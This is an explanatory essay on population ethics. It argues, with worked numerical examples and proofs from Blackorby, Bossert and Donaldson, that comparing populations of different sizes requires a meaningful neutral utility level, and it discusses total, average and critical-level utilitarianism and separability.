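# Why comparing populations of different sizes requires a meaningful neutral utility level

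## Utility scales and populations of different sizes

Population ethics, a field of both moral philosophy and welfare economics, compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist. Its questions arise in ordinary policy decisions, such as how much to spend on prenatal care and how to design aid to developing countries (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2005, *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*). Much of the field works with utilities, numbers that represent how good each person's life is for that person. How much information these numbers must carry depends on which outcomes are being compared.

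Suppose that in one outcome only Ana and Ben exist, and both live very well, with a utility of 10 each. In a second outcome, Cara exists too, and all three live slightly less well, at 8 each. If Cara existed in both outcomes, at 3 in the first and 8 in the second, a utilitarian would choose the second, because her gain of 5 would outweigh Ana and Ben's combined loss of 4. But Cara doesn't exist in the first outcome, so she has no utility there to subtract from her 8, and no gain to weigh against their loss. To rank the outcomes, we have to know how good a life at 8 is relative to some level that matters for whether an extra life makes things better.

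The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson argued in the 1990s that comparisons between populations of different sizes require more information about utility than comparisons involving a fixed group of people. They proposed supplying this information by giving one level of utility a fixed meaning for everyone, such as the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

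### What a utility number stands for

In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (1999), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson use utility as an index of how good a person's life is from that person's own point of view. A good life in this sense includes enjoyment and freedom from pain, as well as health, length of life, liberty, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships. The index need not match the person's preferences, because people are sometimes badly informed or irrational, and sometimes care more about others than about themselves. It also covers the person's whole life. In their 2005 paper, Blackorby and colleagues warn that a period-by-period index would lead to counterintuitive advice about ending lives.

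A rule for ranking outcomes then compares the lists of lifetime utilities in each outcome and determines which list is better. Many people think other things matter too, such as whether people get what they deserve. As the philosopher Greaves notes in *Population axiology*, they can still ask the question about Ana, Ben and Cara by supposing that the two outcomes are alike in all those other respects.

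### Arbitrary zeros and arbitrary units

Temperature can be measured on several scales. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 273.15 kelvin, by the conversions in *SI Units*, a reference page from NIST, the US standards agency. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit involves multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, which changes both the size of the degree and the position of zero. The conversion preserves ratios between temperature differences. A warming from 10 to 20 °C is twice as large as a warming from 20 to 25 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the increases are 18 and 9 degrees. Ratios between the readings themselves change, since a reading of 20 °C is double a reading of 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A temperature can also be below zero on one scale and above zero on the other, as −10 °C is 14 °F.

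The kelvin scale is different because its zero is absolute zero, the coldest possible temperature, rather than a point chosen by convention. The size of the degree is still a choice, but changing it would multiply every reading by the same number and leave the ratios between readings unchanged.

The position of the zero matters when one adds readings. Take two cold stores at −10 °C and three at −8 °C. In Celsius, the readings sum to −20 for the pair and −24 for the trio, so the pair has the higher sum. In Fahrenheit, the sums are 28 and 52.8, so the trio does. If each group had two stores, the order could not reverse, because the 32 added in converting to Fahrenheit would enter both sums twice. Utilitarians add utilities, so the same kind of reversal can occur when they compare populations of different sizes.

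### Admissible transformations and information invariance

An admissible transformation changes the utility numbers without changing the facts they represent, just as switching from centimetres to inches leaves lengths unchanged. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the same comparison.) A statement about utilities is meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Otherwise, its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

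Information invariance requires that the social ranking of outcomes also stay the same under every admissible transformation. Without it, a rule could prefer the pair to the trio with one set of utility numbers and the trio with another, even though no one's life had changed. The requirement is harder to meet when the numbers carry less information, because more transformations are then admissible and the ranking must stay the same under all of them.

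The argument uses three classes of transformation. In all three, uᵢ is the utility of person i, and b is a positive number that is the same for everybody.

| Kind of information | Admissible transformation | Gains and losses comparable between people | Levels comparable between people | Position above or below zero meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit comparability | uᵢ becomes aᵢ + b·uᵢ | Yes | No | No |
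| Full comparability | uᵢ becomes a + b·uᵢ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ratio scale | uᵢ becomes b·uᵢ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first and second rows differ only in the subscript on aᵢ, which allows a different constant to be added to each person's utility. Suppose a policy takes Ana from 6 to 9 and Ben from 12 to 10. Under unit comparability, we may double both people's numbers and then add 100 to Ana's alone. Ana now goes from 112 to 118 and Ben from 24 to 20. Her gain is still one and a half times his loss, but she now appears far better off than Ben, when before she appeared worse off. The statement "Ana is worse off than Ben" is therefore not meaningful under unit comparability. Under full comparability, the 100 must be added to both people's numbers, so Ana goes from 112 to 118 and Ben from 124 to 120, and Ana is still worse off than Ben.

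Under full comparability, adding the same constant to everybody's utility changes no comparison of levels or differences. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, points out that the utilities therefore cannot be used to distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches. He also remarks that economists at least seem to regard full comparability as rich in information. A ratio scale does not allow a constant to be added. Only the unit is arbitrary, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, observe that ratios between two people's utilities keep their value when the unit changes.

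Critics have long complained that theorists in this literature assume comparability between people without saying where it comes from. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, offer a basis for comparing units of utility. Suppose that adding t units of some good to an outcome raises each person's utility by exactly t, whatever the starting point. The good then serves as a common measure, so a utility difference of t has the same interpretation for everyone. Their theory extends this from ordinary goods to any family of changes that behaves like adding a quantity. It gives conditions under which a planner may justifiably treat utility differences as lying on one scale, though they do not claim that the resulting numbers record what people literally feel.

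A common unit based on a good fixes each person's utility only up to an additive constant. If we add 50 to Ana's utility in every outcome, t more units of the good still raise it by t. Even if we found a common unit, the zero of each person's scale would therefore be as arbitrary as before, which matters when we compare populations of different sizes.

### The neutral level and the critical level

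The neutral level is the utility of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about how to define such a life. In the 2005 paper, Blackorby and colleagues define it as one that is as good, for the person, as a life without any experiences. A life above the neutral level is worth living as a whole, and a life below it is not. Most writers set the neutral level at zero by convention.

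The critical level is the utility at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Because it concerns how outcomes are ranked, it depends on which ethical rule is correct as well as on what lives are like. One can be sure that Cara's life is good for her and still be unsure whether her existence makes the world better.

Total utilitarians see no gap between the two levels, because they hold that lives worth living are good and that more of a good thing is better. Blackorby and his co-authors reject this inference. They argue that people who never exist have no interests, so nobody gains by coming into existence, and that a life can be good for the person living it without its creation being an improvement. Whoever is right, the disagreement makes sense only if the two levels are separate ideas. If "neutral" simply meant "makes no difference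 to the value of the outcome", the levels would be the same by definition.

The choice of which level to set to zero can obscure the distinction between neutrality and the critical level. In the 1999 handbook chapter, Blackorby and colleagues mention that the economists Peter Hammond and Partha Dasgupta set the critical level to zero and place it above neutrality, so a neutral life has negative utility on their scale. This difference in notation is harmless as long as one remembers which level is set to zero.

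### Three utilitarian rules

For an outcome with n people, and with utilities measured so that a neutral life is at zero, the three rules assign these values:

- Total utilitarianism: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Average utilitarianism: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Critical-level utilitarianism: (u₁ − α) + (u₂ − α) + … + (uₙ − α), where α is a fixed critical level

Each rule ranks outcomes by the value it assigns. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, all three rules rank them the same way, because dividing both sums by n or subtracting nα from both cannot change which is larger. Greaves concludes that accepting utilitarianism for a fixed population does not settle the choice among these rules and others.

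These principles rank the pair and the trio in the opening example differently. The totals are 20 for the pair and 24 for the trio, so total utilitarianism favours the trio. The averages are 10 and 8, so average utilitarianism favours the pair. The critical-level utilitarian ranking depends on α. With α at 5, the pair's value is 10 and the trio's is 9, so the pair ranks higher. With α at 3, the values are 14 and 15, so the trio ranks higher.

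The rules also imply different critical levels. The critical level is the neutral level under total utilitarianism and α under critical-level utilitarianism, regardless of who else exists. Under average utilitarianism, it is the average utility of the people already there. If Ana and Ben each have a utility of 10, adding a third person leaves the outcome equally good only if that person also has a utility of 10.

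A positive α is mainly a response to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Under total utilitarianism, any population of excellent lives is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely above neutral. Blackorby and his co-authors find this unacceptable and therefore recommend a critical level above neutrality. Greaves sets out an objection to a positive α, which is that a person whose life is worth living, but whose utility is below α, makes the outcome worse by existing. Both this objection and the objection to total utilitarianism refer to lives just above neutral, so neither can be stated on a scale where "above neutral" has no meaning.

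### The axioms

The formal argument starts from conditions on the ranking of outcomes that are weaker than these rules. The next step is to find which rules, if any, satisfy those conditions under a given kind of utility information. Six conditions come up repeatedly.

- *Anonymity*: exchanging utilities among the people in an outcome, so that the same numbers go to different individuals, leaves the outcome equally good.
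- *Weak Pareto*: if the same people exist in two outcomes and every one of them has a higher utility in the first, the first is better.
- *Strong Pareto*: if the same people exist in two outcomes, nobody has a lower utility in the first and at least one person has a higher one, the first is better.
- *Continuity*: for a population of a given size, small changes in utilities never cause a sudden jump in the ranking.
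- *Separability across populations*: the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on people who exist in both and are equally well off in both.
- *Existence of a critical level*: for any outcome there is some utility at which one could add a person, leaving everyone else unaffected, and get an outcome that is equally good.

A weaker version of the last condition requires a critical level for at least one outcome, and the two versions are equivalent if separability holds.

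Anonymity, continuity and the two Pareto conditions, as stated here, compare outcomes of equal size, so on their own they do not determine the ranking in the example of Ana, Ben and Cara. Separability and the existence of a critical level connect populations of different sizes, and most of the controversy is about separability. Total and critical-level utilitarianism satisfy all six conditions, but average utilitarianism violates separability. Under average utilitarianism, whether a child with a utility of 8 improves the world depends on whether the average for everyone else who ever lives is below 8, so the answer depends partly on the welfare of people who died thousands of years ago. Many readers see this as a defect in the rule, while defenders of averages will say it shows that separability is too strong a condition.

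### From Sen's classification to the 1999 paper

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual preference orderings into a social ordering meets a short list of mild conditions. Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), attributed this result to the limited information that orderings provide. He replaced them with utility functions and classified the possible kinds of utility information by their admissible transformations. As Roberts recounts, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed in 1977 that under unit comparability, anonymity and counterparts of Arrow's conditions, the social ranking must be utilitarian whenever the sums of utility differ. These results concerned a fixed set of people. In *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (1999, first circulated in 1996), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson extended Sen's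 classification to variable populations. They found that avoiding impossibility results requires more utility information than it does for a fixed population, and that unit comparability no longer suffices. To provide the missing information, they proposed norms, which are rules that assign the same number to a specified kind of life for everyone, such as zero to a neutral life.

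## Why comparing gains and losses is not enough

As long as the same people exist in every outcome, a utilitarian needs to know only how much each person gains or loses. Unit comparability provides this information, because moving the zero of Ana's scale does not change the size of her gain. When outcomes differ in who exists or how many people exist, gains and losses are not enough. The additional information we need depends on whether the number of people changes or only their identities do.

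### Why the zeros cancel for a fixed population

Let uᵢ be person i's utility in one outcome and vᵢ the same person's utility in another. Under unit comparability, we may replace these numbers with aᵢ + b·uᵢ and aᵢ + b·vᵢ. Each person's constant aᵢ is the same in both outcomes. Writing Σ for the sum over everybody, the difference between the new totals is

Σ(aᵢ + b·uᵢ) − Σ(aᵢ + b·vᵢ) = b·(Σuᵢ − Σvᵢ).

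Each aᵢ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Since b is positive, the difference keeps its sign and the ranking stays the same. For example, the earlier policy that moves Ana from 6 to 9 and Ben from 12 to 10 raises the total from 18 to 19. If we double both people's numbers and add 100 to Ana's, the total rises from 136 to 138. The increase doubles because the numbers do, and the added 100 has no effect on it. Caradonna and Raines rely on the same cancellation, by which the constants that their common unit does not determine have no effect on how a utilitarian planner ranks outcomes.

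We can also state utilitarianism without totals, by adding up the changes uᵢ − vᵢ directly. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) formulates a version that combines the intervals between each person's levels of well-being in the two outcomes. Nebel points out that this version requires everyone to have a level of well-being in both outcomes. It therefore cannot rank the two outcomes in the example of Ana, Ben and Cara. We can compute a sum of utilities in that example, but the resulting ranking may depend on where we put the zeros.

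### The theorem behind unit comparability

Unit comparability, which allows comparisons of gains and losses between people, looked like enough information for utilitarians partly because of a theorem that d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977). They consider a planner who ranks at least three possible states of a fixed society. Besides anonymity, strong Pareto and information invariance under unit comparability, they require the ranking of any two states to depend only on people's utilities in those two states. Adding up utilities is the only rule that meets all these conditions. If the planner could make no comparisons between people, Arrow's theorem would apply and leave only dictatorship, in which one person's interests always decide.

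In their handbook chapter, Blackorby and colleagues prove a stronger version that needs only anonymity, weak Pareto and invariance to the separate shifts. A two-person example shows how the proof works. Suppose Ana and Ben have utilities of 12 and 6 in one outcome and 9 each in another, so both totals are 18. Subtract 9 from Ana's utility in both outcomes and 6 from Ben's. The outcomes become (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are equally good by anonymity. By invariance, the original outcomes are equally good too.

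If the second outcome had been 8 each, its total would have been only 16. Weak Pareto implies that 9 each is better than 8 each, and we have just seen that (12, 6) is as good as 9 each, so (12, 6), which has the larger total, is better than 8 each. For larger groups, the proof repeats the subtracting and rearranging until only zeros are left.

Every subtraction in this proof applies to one person's utility in both outcomes, so the theorem does not cover cases where someone exists in only one of them.

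### Different people, but the same number

Choices made now affect who will exist in the future as well as how many people will exist. For instance, a policy that leads couples to have children a few years later may change who is in the next generation without changing its size. In the smallest case of this kind, only person 1 exists in one outcome, with a utility of 1, and only person 2 exists in the other, with a utility of 0.

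To compare these outcomes, we need anonymity in a form that also covers different people. It should make no difference who has a given utility, even if the people in one outcome do not exist in the other. With this version of anonymity, weak Pareto and unit comparability lead to a contradiction:

1. By weak Pareto, person 1 alone at 1 is better than person 1 alone at 0.
2. By anonymity, person 1 alone at 0 is exactly as good as person 2 alone at 0.
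3. Person 1 alone at 1 is therefore better than person 2 alone at 0.
4. Now add 2 to person 2's utility in every outcome and leave person 1's numbers as they are. Unit comparability permits this, so the new numbers describe the same two lives. Person 2 is now at 2 and person 1 is still at 1, and the reasoning in steps 1 to 3 makes the outcome with person 2 better.
5. Information invariance requires the same ranking before and after the shift, but the ranking has reversed.

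No rule that satisfies anonymity and weak Pareto can avoid this. With one person in each outcome, total and average utilitarianism both value the outcome at that person's utility, and critical-level utilitarianism values it at that utility minus α. All three therefore rank the outcome with the higher utility as better. So does a non-utilitarian rule that judges an outcome by its worst-off member. Denying that outcomes with different people can be ranked does not help either, because the proof does not require every pair of outcomes to be ranked, and anyone who refuses to compare person 1 alone at 0 with person 2 alone at 0 rejects anonymity.

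Perhaps anonymity is the premise to give up. Under unit comparability, equal numbers do not mean that two people are equally well off, so it is unclear why a life at 0 should be an equally good outcome whoever lives it. The fixed-population theorem also uses anonymity under unit comparability, but the condition seems harmless there because, for a fixed population, it can be understood as impartiality between gains. When (3, 0) changes to (0, 3), Ana loses 3 and Ben gains 3, and an impartial judge lets the two changes cancel.

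Blackorby and colleagues state this idea as an axiom called incremental equity. Under this axiom, adding a given amount to one person's utility is as good as adding it to anyone else's. For a fixed population, incremental equity and weak Pareto together imply utilitarianism, without any assumption about invariance. But if nobody exists in both outcomes, there are no gains to be impartial between. Impartiality can then concern only how well off people are, which requires comparing their utility levels. The objection to anonymity is therefore fair, but it amounts to accepting that unit comparability provides too little information.

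Full comparability removes the contradiction. Adding 2 to person 2's utility now requires adding 2 to person 1's, so the utilities become 3 and 2 and person 1 stays ahead. It is enough to know that person 1 is better off than person 2, without a common unit or a meaningful zero. Blackorby and colleagues therefore conclude that, given anonymity and weak Pareto, a rule for varying populations can exist only if utility levels are comparable between people.

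The same problem arises in larger populations that overlap only in part. Suppose the totals in two outcomes are U and V. After a separate shift of each person's scale and a common change of unit, the difference between the totals is

b·(U − V) + (the sum of aᵢ over people who exist only in the first outcome) − (the sum of aᵢ over people who exist only in the second).

The shifts still cancel for everyone who exists in both outcomes. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cara, only the constant on Cara's scale remains. If all the constants are equal, as full comparability requires, the two sums cancel whenever the populations are the same size.

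### Different numbers of people

Suppose everyone's well-being is measured on a common scale, so that levels, gains and losses are all comparable. One outcome contains two people with a utility of 5 each, and another contains three people with a utility of 4 each. The totals are 10 and 12, so total utilitarianism favours the larger population. Now subtract 3 from every utility, which full comparability permits. The two people are now at 2 each and the three are at 1 each, so the totals are 4 and 3, and total utilitarianism favours the smaller population.

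Nobody's life has changed, and each of the two people is still better off than each of the three by the same amount. The ranking has reversed because subtracting 3 from each person's utility lowered the two-person total by 6 and the three-person total by 9.

Critical-level utilitarianism has the same difficulty if its critical level is a fixed number. With a critical level of 1, the original values are 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 and 3 × (4 − 1) = 9, so the larger population ranks higher. After the subtraction, the values are 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 and 3 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the smaller one ranks higher. Moving the critical level from 1 to −2 along with everything else would preserve the original ranking, but this assumes that we can identify the same level on every scale. The average utilitarian ranking doesn't change, since both averages fall by 3.

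The general case takes one line of algebra. Let the first outcome have n people with an average utility of ū, and the second m people with an average of v̄. If every utility u becomes a + b·u, the difference between the totals becomes

b·(n·ū − m·v̄) + a·(n − m).

The first term always has the same sign as the original difference. The second term is zero if n equals m. Otherwise it can be as large as we like, positive or negative, because full comparability puts no limit on a. So for any two populations of different sizes, not just the two people and three people in the example, some admissible shift makes total utilitarianism favour the first population, and another makes it favour the second.

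A similar calculation for critical-level utilitarianism gives a second term of (a − α)·(n − m). Adding a to everyone's utility therefore has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the critical level by a. On a scale without a meaningful zero, choosing where to put zero in effect also means choosing how good a life must be for its addition to count as an improvement.

### The break-even level

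To use total utilitarianism, we have to measure utilities from the neutral level. If that level is at c on the scale we happen to be using, the two outcomes are worth n·(ū − c) and m·(v̄ − c). Setting these equal and solving for c gives the break-even level, which is the neutral level at which total utilitarianism is indifferent between the two outcomes:

(m·v̄ − n·ū) / (m − n).

A population of two people at utility 5 and a population of three people at utility 4 are equally good if the neutral level is (12 − 10) / (3 − 2) = 2. The larger population is better if the neutral level is below 2, and the smaller one is better if it is above 2.

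| Neutral level on the original scale | Value of two people at 5 | Value of three people at 4 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | Three people |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | Three people |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Equally good |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Two people |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Two people |

The neutral level can matter even when everyone in the larger population is better off than everyone in the smaller one. Suppose the smaller population has two people at 4 and the larger has three people at 5. The break-even level is (15 − 8) / (3 − 2) = 7. If the neutral level is 8, all five lives are bad for the people living them. The smaller population is then worth −8 and the larger −9, so the smaller one is better according to total utilitarianism. The harm of a third bad life outweighs the benefit of the other two being slightly less bad.

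How precisely we need to know the neutral level depends on the sizes of the populations. If we compare two people at 5 with a thousand at 4, the break-even level is 3,990 / 998, or about 3.998. As the larger population grows, the break-even level approaches 4. Total utilitarianism therefore favours a large enough population at 4 as long as a life at 4 is above neutral, however slightly, which leads to the repugnant conclusion. To apply the rule to such a case, we would have to know whether the lives in the larger population are above or below neutral, even if they are extremely close to it.

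The break-even level moves with the scale. If every utility u becomes a + b·u, a break-even level of c becomes a + b·c. Subtracting 3 from everyone's utility in the original example moves the break-even level from 2 to −1, and a life at −1 on the new scale is exactly as good as a life at 2 on the old one. With full comparability, we can therefore identify how good a life at the break-even level would be, and even describe such a life in detail. But we could not tell from the utilities whether it would be good or bad for the person living it.

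### Fixing the unit does not fix the zero

A natural unit of well-being would not solve the problem. Suppose psychologists found one, so that a gain of 1 had the same absolute size on every acceptable scale. In the terms used above, b would always equal 1, but the zero could still move. Blackorby and colleagues call this translation-scale measurability when each person's zero can move separately. Blackorby and Bossert define a counterpart in which everyone's zero must move together, so that levels are comparable as well.

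Neither kind of scale helps, because both reversals above already had b equal to 1, so the size of a unit never changed. In the one-person case we added 2 to person 2's utility, and in the other we subtracted 3 from everybody's.

Changing the unit, however, can never reverse a total utilitarian ranking if the zero stays in place. For example, doubling every utility turns totals of 10 and 12 into 20 and 24. Total utilitarianism therefore requires a fixed zero but not a fixed unit. Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive critical level requires both, because we can't apply a critical level of 1 unit above neutral without knowing how much well-being a unit represents.

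### Comparable levels and a fixed zero

The need for comparable levels is different from the need for a fixed zero, but the two are easy to confuse because both problems come from constants added to utilities. The table shows when the total utilitarian ranking stays the same under every admissible transformation.

| Outcomes being compared | Unit comparability | Full comparability | Ratio scale |
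|---|---|---|---|
| Same people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different people, same number | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different numbers of people | No | No | Yes |

To compare outcomes that contain different people, we must be able to compare those people's levels of utility. If each outcome contains one person and we know which of them is better off, we can rank the outcomes without knowing whether either life is worth living. If the outcomes contain different numbers of people, comparing their totals also requires a fixed zero. Even if we know that each of two people in one outcome is better off than each of three in the other, we do not know whether the third person's life adds to the total or subtracts from it.

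The two requirements also differ in how many rules they affect. Without comparable levels, no rule can satisfy both anonymity and weak Pareto. Without a fixed zero, the average rule still gives a stable ranking of populations of different sizes, but total utilitarianism and critical-level utilitarianism with a fixed number as its critical level do not.

Comparing levels and having a neutral level are also easy to confuse because one assumption can provide both. Suppose people's utilities share a unit and we set each person's zero at a neutral life. If neutral lives are equally good for everyone, we can compare people's levels by how far each person is above or below zero. But we can't identify the neutral level just by comparing people's levels.

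Raschka (2024), in *Essays in Welfare Economics*, shows that adding up gains and losses can still work if we assume that, for each person who does not exist in an outcome, some level of existence is exactly as valuable as that person's non-existence. A person who exists in only one of two outcomes then has a gain or loss between them, like everyone else. If we add a constant to that person's utility scale, the level equal in value to non-existence shifts by the same amount, so the constant cancels just as it does for a fixed population.

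Raschka interprets this level in two ways. If it is the neutral level, adding up the gains and losses yields total utilitarianism, and if it is the critical level, adding them up yields critical-level utilitarianism. Blackorby and his co-authors reject the claim that people can gain by coming into existence, and the second interpretation does not require it.

Either way, the assumption supplies the information that was missing in the case of Ana, Ben and Cara. Ana and Ben each lose 2 if Cara exists, and she has a utility of 8. If her non-existence counts as a utility level of c, her existence counts as a gain of 8 − c, which outweighs their combined loss of 4 only if c is below 4. This threshold is also the example's break-even level, (24 − 20) / (3 − 2) = 4, which is why the trio was better at a critical level of 3 and the pair was better at 5.

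## A common scale without a fixed zero

Average utilitarianism ranks populations the same way wherever we put the zero of a common scale. It is almost the only rule that does, given a few conditions that utilitarians usually accept for a fixed population. If we also require separability across populations, no rule with a critical level meets all the conditions. Both results depend on how changing the scale affects critical levels.

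### The critical level moves with the scale

Let u be the list of utilities in an outcome, let (u, c) be the same outcome with one more person at utility level c, and let C(u) be the critical level of u. Strong Pareto ensures that u has at most one critical level. If c′ is higher than c, (u, c′) is better than (u, c), so they can't both be exactly as good as u.

Now change every utility x to a + b·x, as full comparability permits.

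1. By definition, (u, C(u)) is as good as u.
2. By information invariance, the two outcomes are still equally good after the change of scale, which puts the added person at a + b·C(u).
3. So a + b·C(u) is a critical level for the rescaled list, and there can be only one. In symbols, C(a + b·u) = a + b·C(u).

This equation requires only that the critical level correspond to the same kind of life on every scale. But a rule that ranks outcomes by their utilities alone has to assign a single critical level to each list of numbers, and some changes of scale leave every number in a list unchanged while changing all other numbers.

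Suppose everybody in an outcome is at 10 and the critical level is 7. Now double all utilities and subtract 10. A utility of 10 stays at 10, but 7 becomes 4. The list of utilities hasn't changed, so its critical level should still be 7, yet by the equation it is 4. Any critical level other than 10 leads to the same contradiction, because the change of scale doubles its distance from 10. In general, if everyone is at k, changing each utility x to k + b·(x − k) keeps k in place. Writing C for the critical level of this population, the equation requires

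C − k = b·(C − k)

for every positive b, which is true only if C = k.

Adding another person at 10 to any number of people at 10 therefore leaves the outcome equally good. Repeating this step implies that one person at 10 is as good as a million people at 10, and the argument does not depend on utilitarianism.

### From equal lives to averages

Most populations contain people at different utility levels, so comparing them requires knowing how the rule ranks populations of the same size. A theorem that the economist Eric Maskin proved in 1978 identifies that ranking for three or more people. In the version presented in Blackorby and colleagues' handbook chapter, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, information invariance under full comparability, and separability for a fixed population. This last condition is weaker than separability across populations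 because it applies only when the same people exist in both outcomes.

The four conditions other than invariance restrict us to rules that add up transformed utilities, g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is continuous and increasing. Such a rule could still give extra weight to people who are badly off. Invariance to changes of zero excludes every g except straight lines and exponential curves, and invariance to changes of unit then excludes the exponentials.

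For example, let g(x) = −e⁻ˣ, and suppose a policy would give two people utilities of 1 each instead of 0 and 3, and affect no one else. Their transformed utilities sum to −0.74 with the policy and −1.05 without it, so the policy is better. If we divide all utilities by 10, the sums become −1.81 and −1.74, and the policy is worse. If the ranking must not depend on the scale's unit or zero, g must be a straight line, and the rule then ranks outcomes by total utility.

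We can now compare two outcomes that contain at least three people each and have average utilities of p and q.

1. By Maskin's theorem, the first outcome is as good as one in which the same number of people are all at p, because the totals are equal.
2. Adding people at p to a population already at p leaves it equally good, so the first outcome is as good as any larger number of people at p.
3. In the same way, the second outcome is as good as any larger number of people at q.
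4. We can therefore give both outcomes the same size, with everybody at p in one and at q in the other. By strong Pareto, the outcome with the higher average is better.

So three people at 12, 5 and 4 are as good as four people at 7, which is better than four people at 6. Nebel notes that this result, Theorem 5 of the 1999 paper, needs only one assumption beyond Maskin's, namely that every outcome has a critical level. He finds averaging implausible and doesn't take the theorem as a reason to accept it.

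### Populations of one or two people

Maskin's theorem doesn't cover populations of one or two. This causes no difficulty when everyone is at 7, because we have already shown that one or two people at 7 are as good as three people at 7.

Two people at different levels are harder to rank. With only two people, strong Pareto already implies separability for a fixed population, as Blackorby and Bossert point out. The remaining conditions then allow a weighted average in which, say, the worse-off person counts twice as much as the better-off one. Under this rule, a pair at 10 and 4 is as good as two people at 6, not 7. The ranking stays the same if the zero or the unit changes. The pair also has a critical level of 4, because three people at 10, 4 and 4 have an average of 6.

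To complete the characterization, we need one more condition for pairs. Incremental equity would do, since together with weak Pareto it implies utilitarianism for a population of any fixed size. Alternatively, we could require that an outcome stay equally good when we add, for each person, another person at the same utility. The pair at 10 and 4 would then be as good as four people at 10, 10, 4 and 4, who are as good as four people at 7. The missing condition for pairs matters for stating the theorem correctly but not for policy, because utilities here cover everyone who ever lives, and no real choice concerns a world where only two people ever live.

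### Why separability across populations leaves no rule

Average utilitarianism satisfies separability for a fixed population but not across populations. Suppose we require the stronger condition and assume that at least one outcome, w, has a critical level, α. Blackorby and colleagues prove that α must then be the critical level of every outcome:

1. By assumption, (w, α) is as good as w.
2. Take any other outcome u and add its people to both sides. They are equally well off in both, so by separability (u, w, α) is as good as (u, w).
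3. The people in w are also equally well off on both sides, so by separability we can remove them. This leaves (u, α) as good as u.

Information invariance leads to a contradiction. If α is the critical level of every outcome, then after a change of scale a + b·α must be too. Since there can be only one critical level, a + b·α = α for every a and every positive b. Setting a and b to 1 gives α + 1 = α, which is impossible.

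Weakening strong Pareto to weak Pareto does not remove the contradiction. Suppose α and α + 1 were both critical levels for every population. Then a population with one person at α and another at α + 1 would be as good as one person at α alone, since adding the person at α + 1 is an addition at a critical level. It would also be as good as one person at α + 1 alone, since α is a critical level too. So a single life at α would be as good as a single life at α + 1, contrary to weak Pareto.

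The proof does not assume utilitarianism, so giving priority to the worse off does not avoid the contradiction. A natural unit of well-being would not avoid it either, because the contradiction arises even when b equals 1.

With a fixed zero and a fixed unit, these ethical conditions are consistent. Blackorby and colleagues show in the handbook chapter that, together with anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, the conditions characterize critical-level utilitarianism and its variants that sum transformed utilities. Because the critical level α is the same for every population, we can compare three people with five by adding two people at α to the three and using the ranking for populations of five. Blackorby and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable for an assumption about measurement to restrict ethical parameters such as critical levels, so they propose adding norms rather than giving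 up separability.

### Should unaffected people matter?

Separability across populations is the most controversial premise of the impossibility theorem. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, defend it with an example adapted from Parfit. A parent with a disabled child can use some resources to raise the child's utility from 0 to 5, or can have a second child and spend the resources on that child, leaving the first at 0 and the second at 6. The parent's utility is 6 in either case, and the only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who died long ago.

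| Euclid's utility | Average with one child | Average with two children | Better outcome under averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | One child |
| −10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Two children |

Under averaging, the parent would have to find out how well Euclid's life went before deciding. Separability makes his life irrelevant.

The 2001 paper also gives the example of colonists who settle on a distant planet and permanently lose contact with Earth. If separability holds, they can evaluate their own options without knowing how many people live on Earth or how well off those people are. Separability also has a practical advantage, since nobody can measure the welfare of everyone who has died or of everyone who will live in the far future.

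One compromise is to let the number of unaffected people matter but not their welfare. Blackorby and colleagues acknowledge that someone could argue for this, but they show that the existence of one more unaffected person could then reverse the decision whether to have a child. Suppose the critical level is 0 for populations of up to three people and 9 for larger ones. With Euclid as the only other person, having the second child is better by 1. If we then discover that Euclid had a twin who was just as well off, having only one child is better by 8.

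This compromise leads to the same impossibility. When we compare u with (u, c), everyone in u is unaffected, so changing their utilities cannot change the ranking. If c is a critical level for one population, it is therefore one for every population of the same size, and invariance again requires a + b·c = c. On a common scale without a fixed zero, a rule with unique critical levels must let the value of an extra life depend on how well off other people are.

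Defenders of such a rule can reply that irrelevance is plausible for Euclid but not for everybody. Jeff McMahan first raised the objection about the dead, and Parfit gave it its usual form, with ancient Egyptians. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) discuss the reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*. They reject averaging but do not think that everyone who finds the Egyptians' welfare irrelevant must accept full separability. Someone might object to inequality only between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. On this view, it could be wrong to create a person with a slightly good life who would be much worse off than their neighbours. The neighbours' welfare would then matter even though the choice doesn't affect them, which isn't absurd in the way that considering the Egyptians' welfare is.

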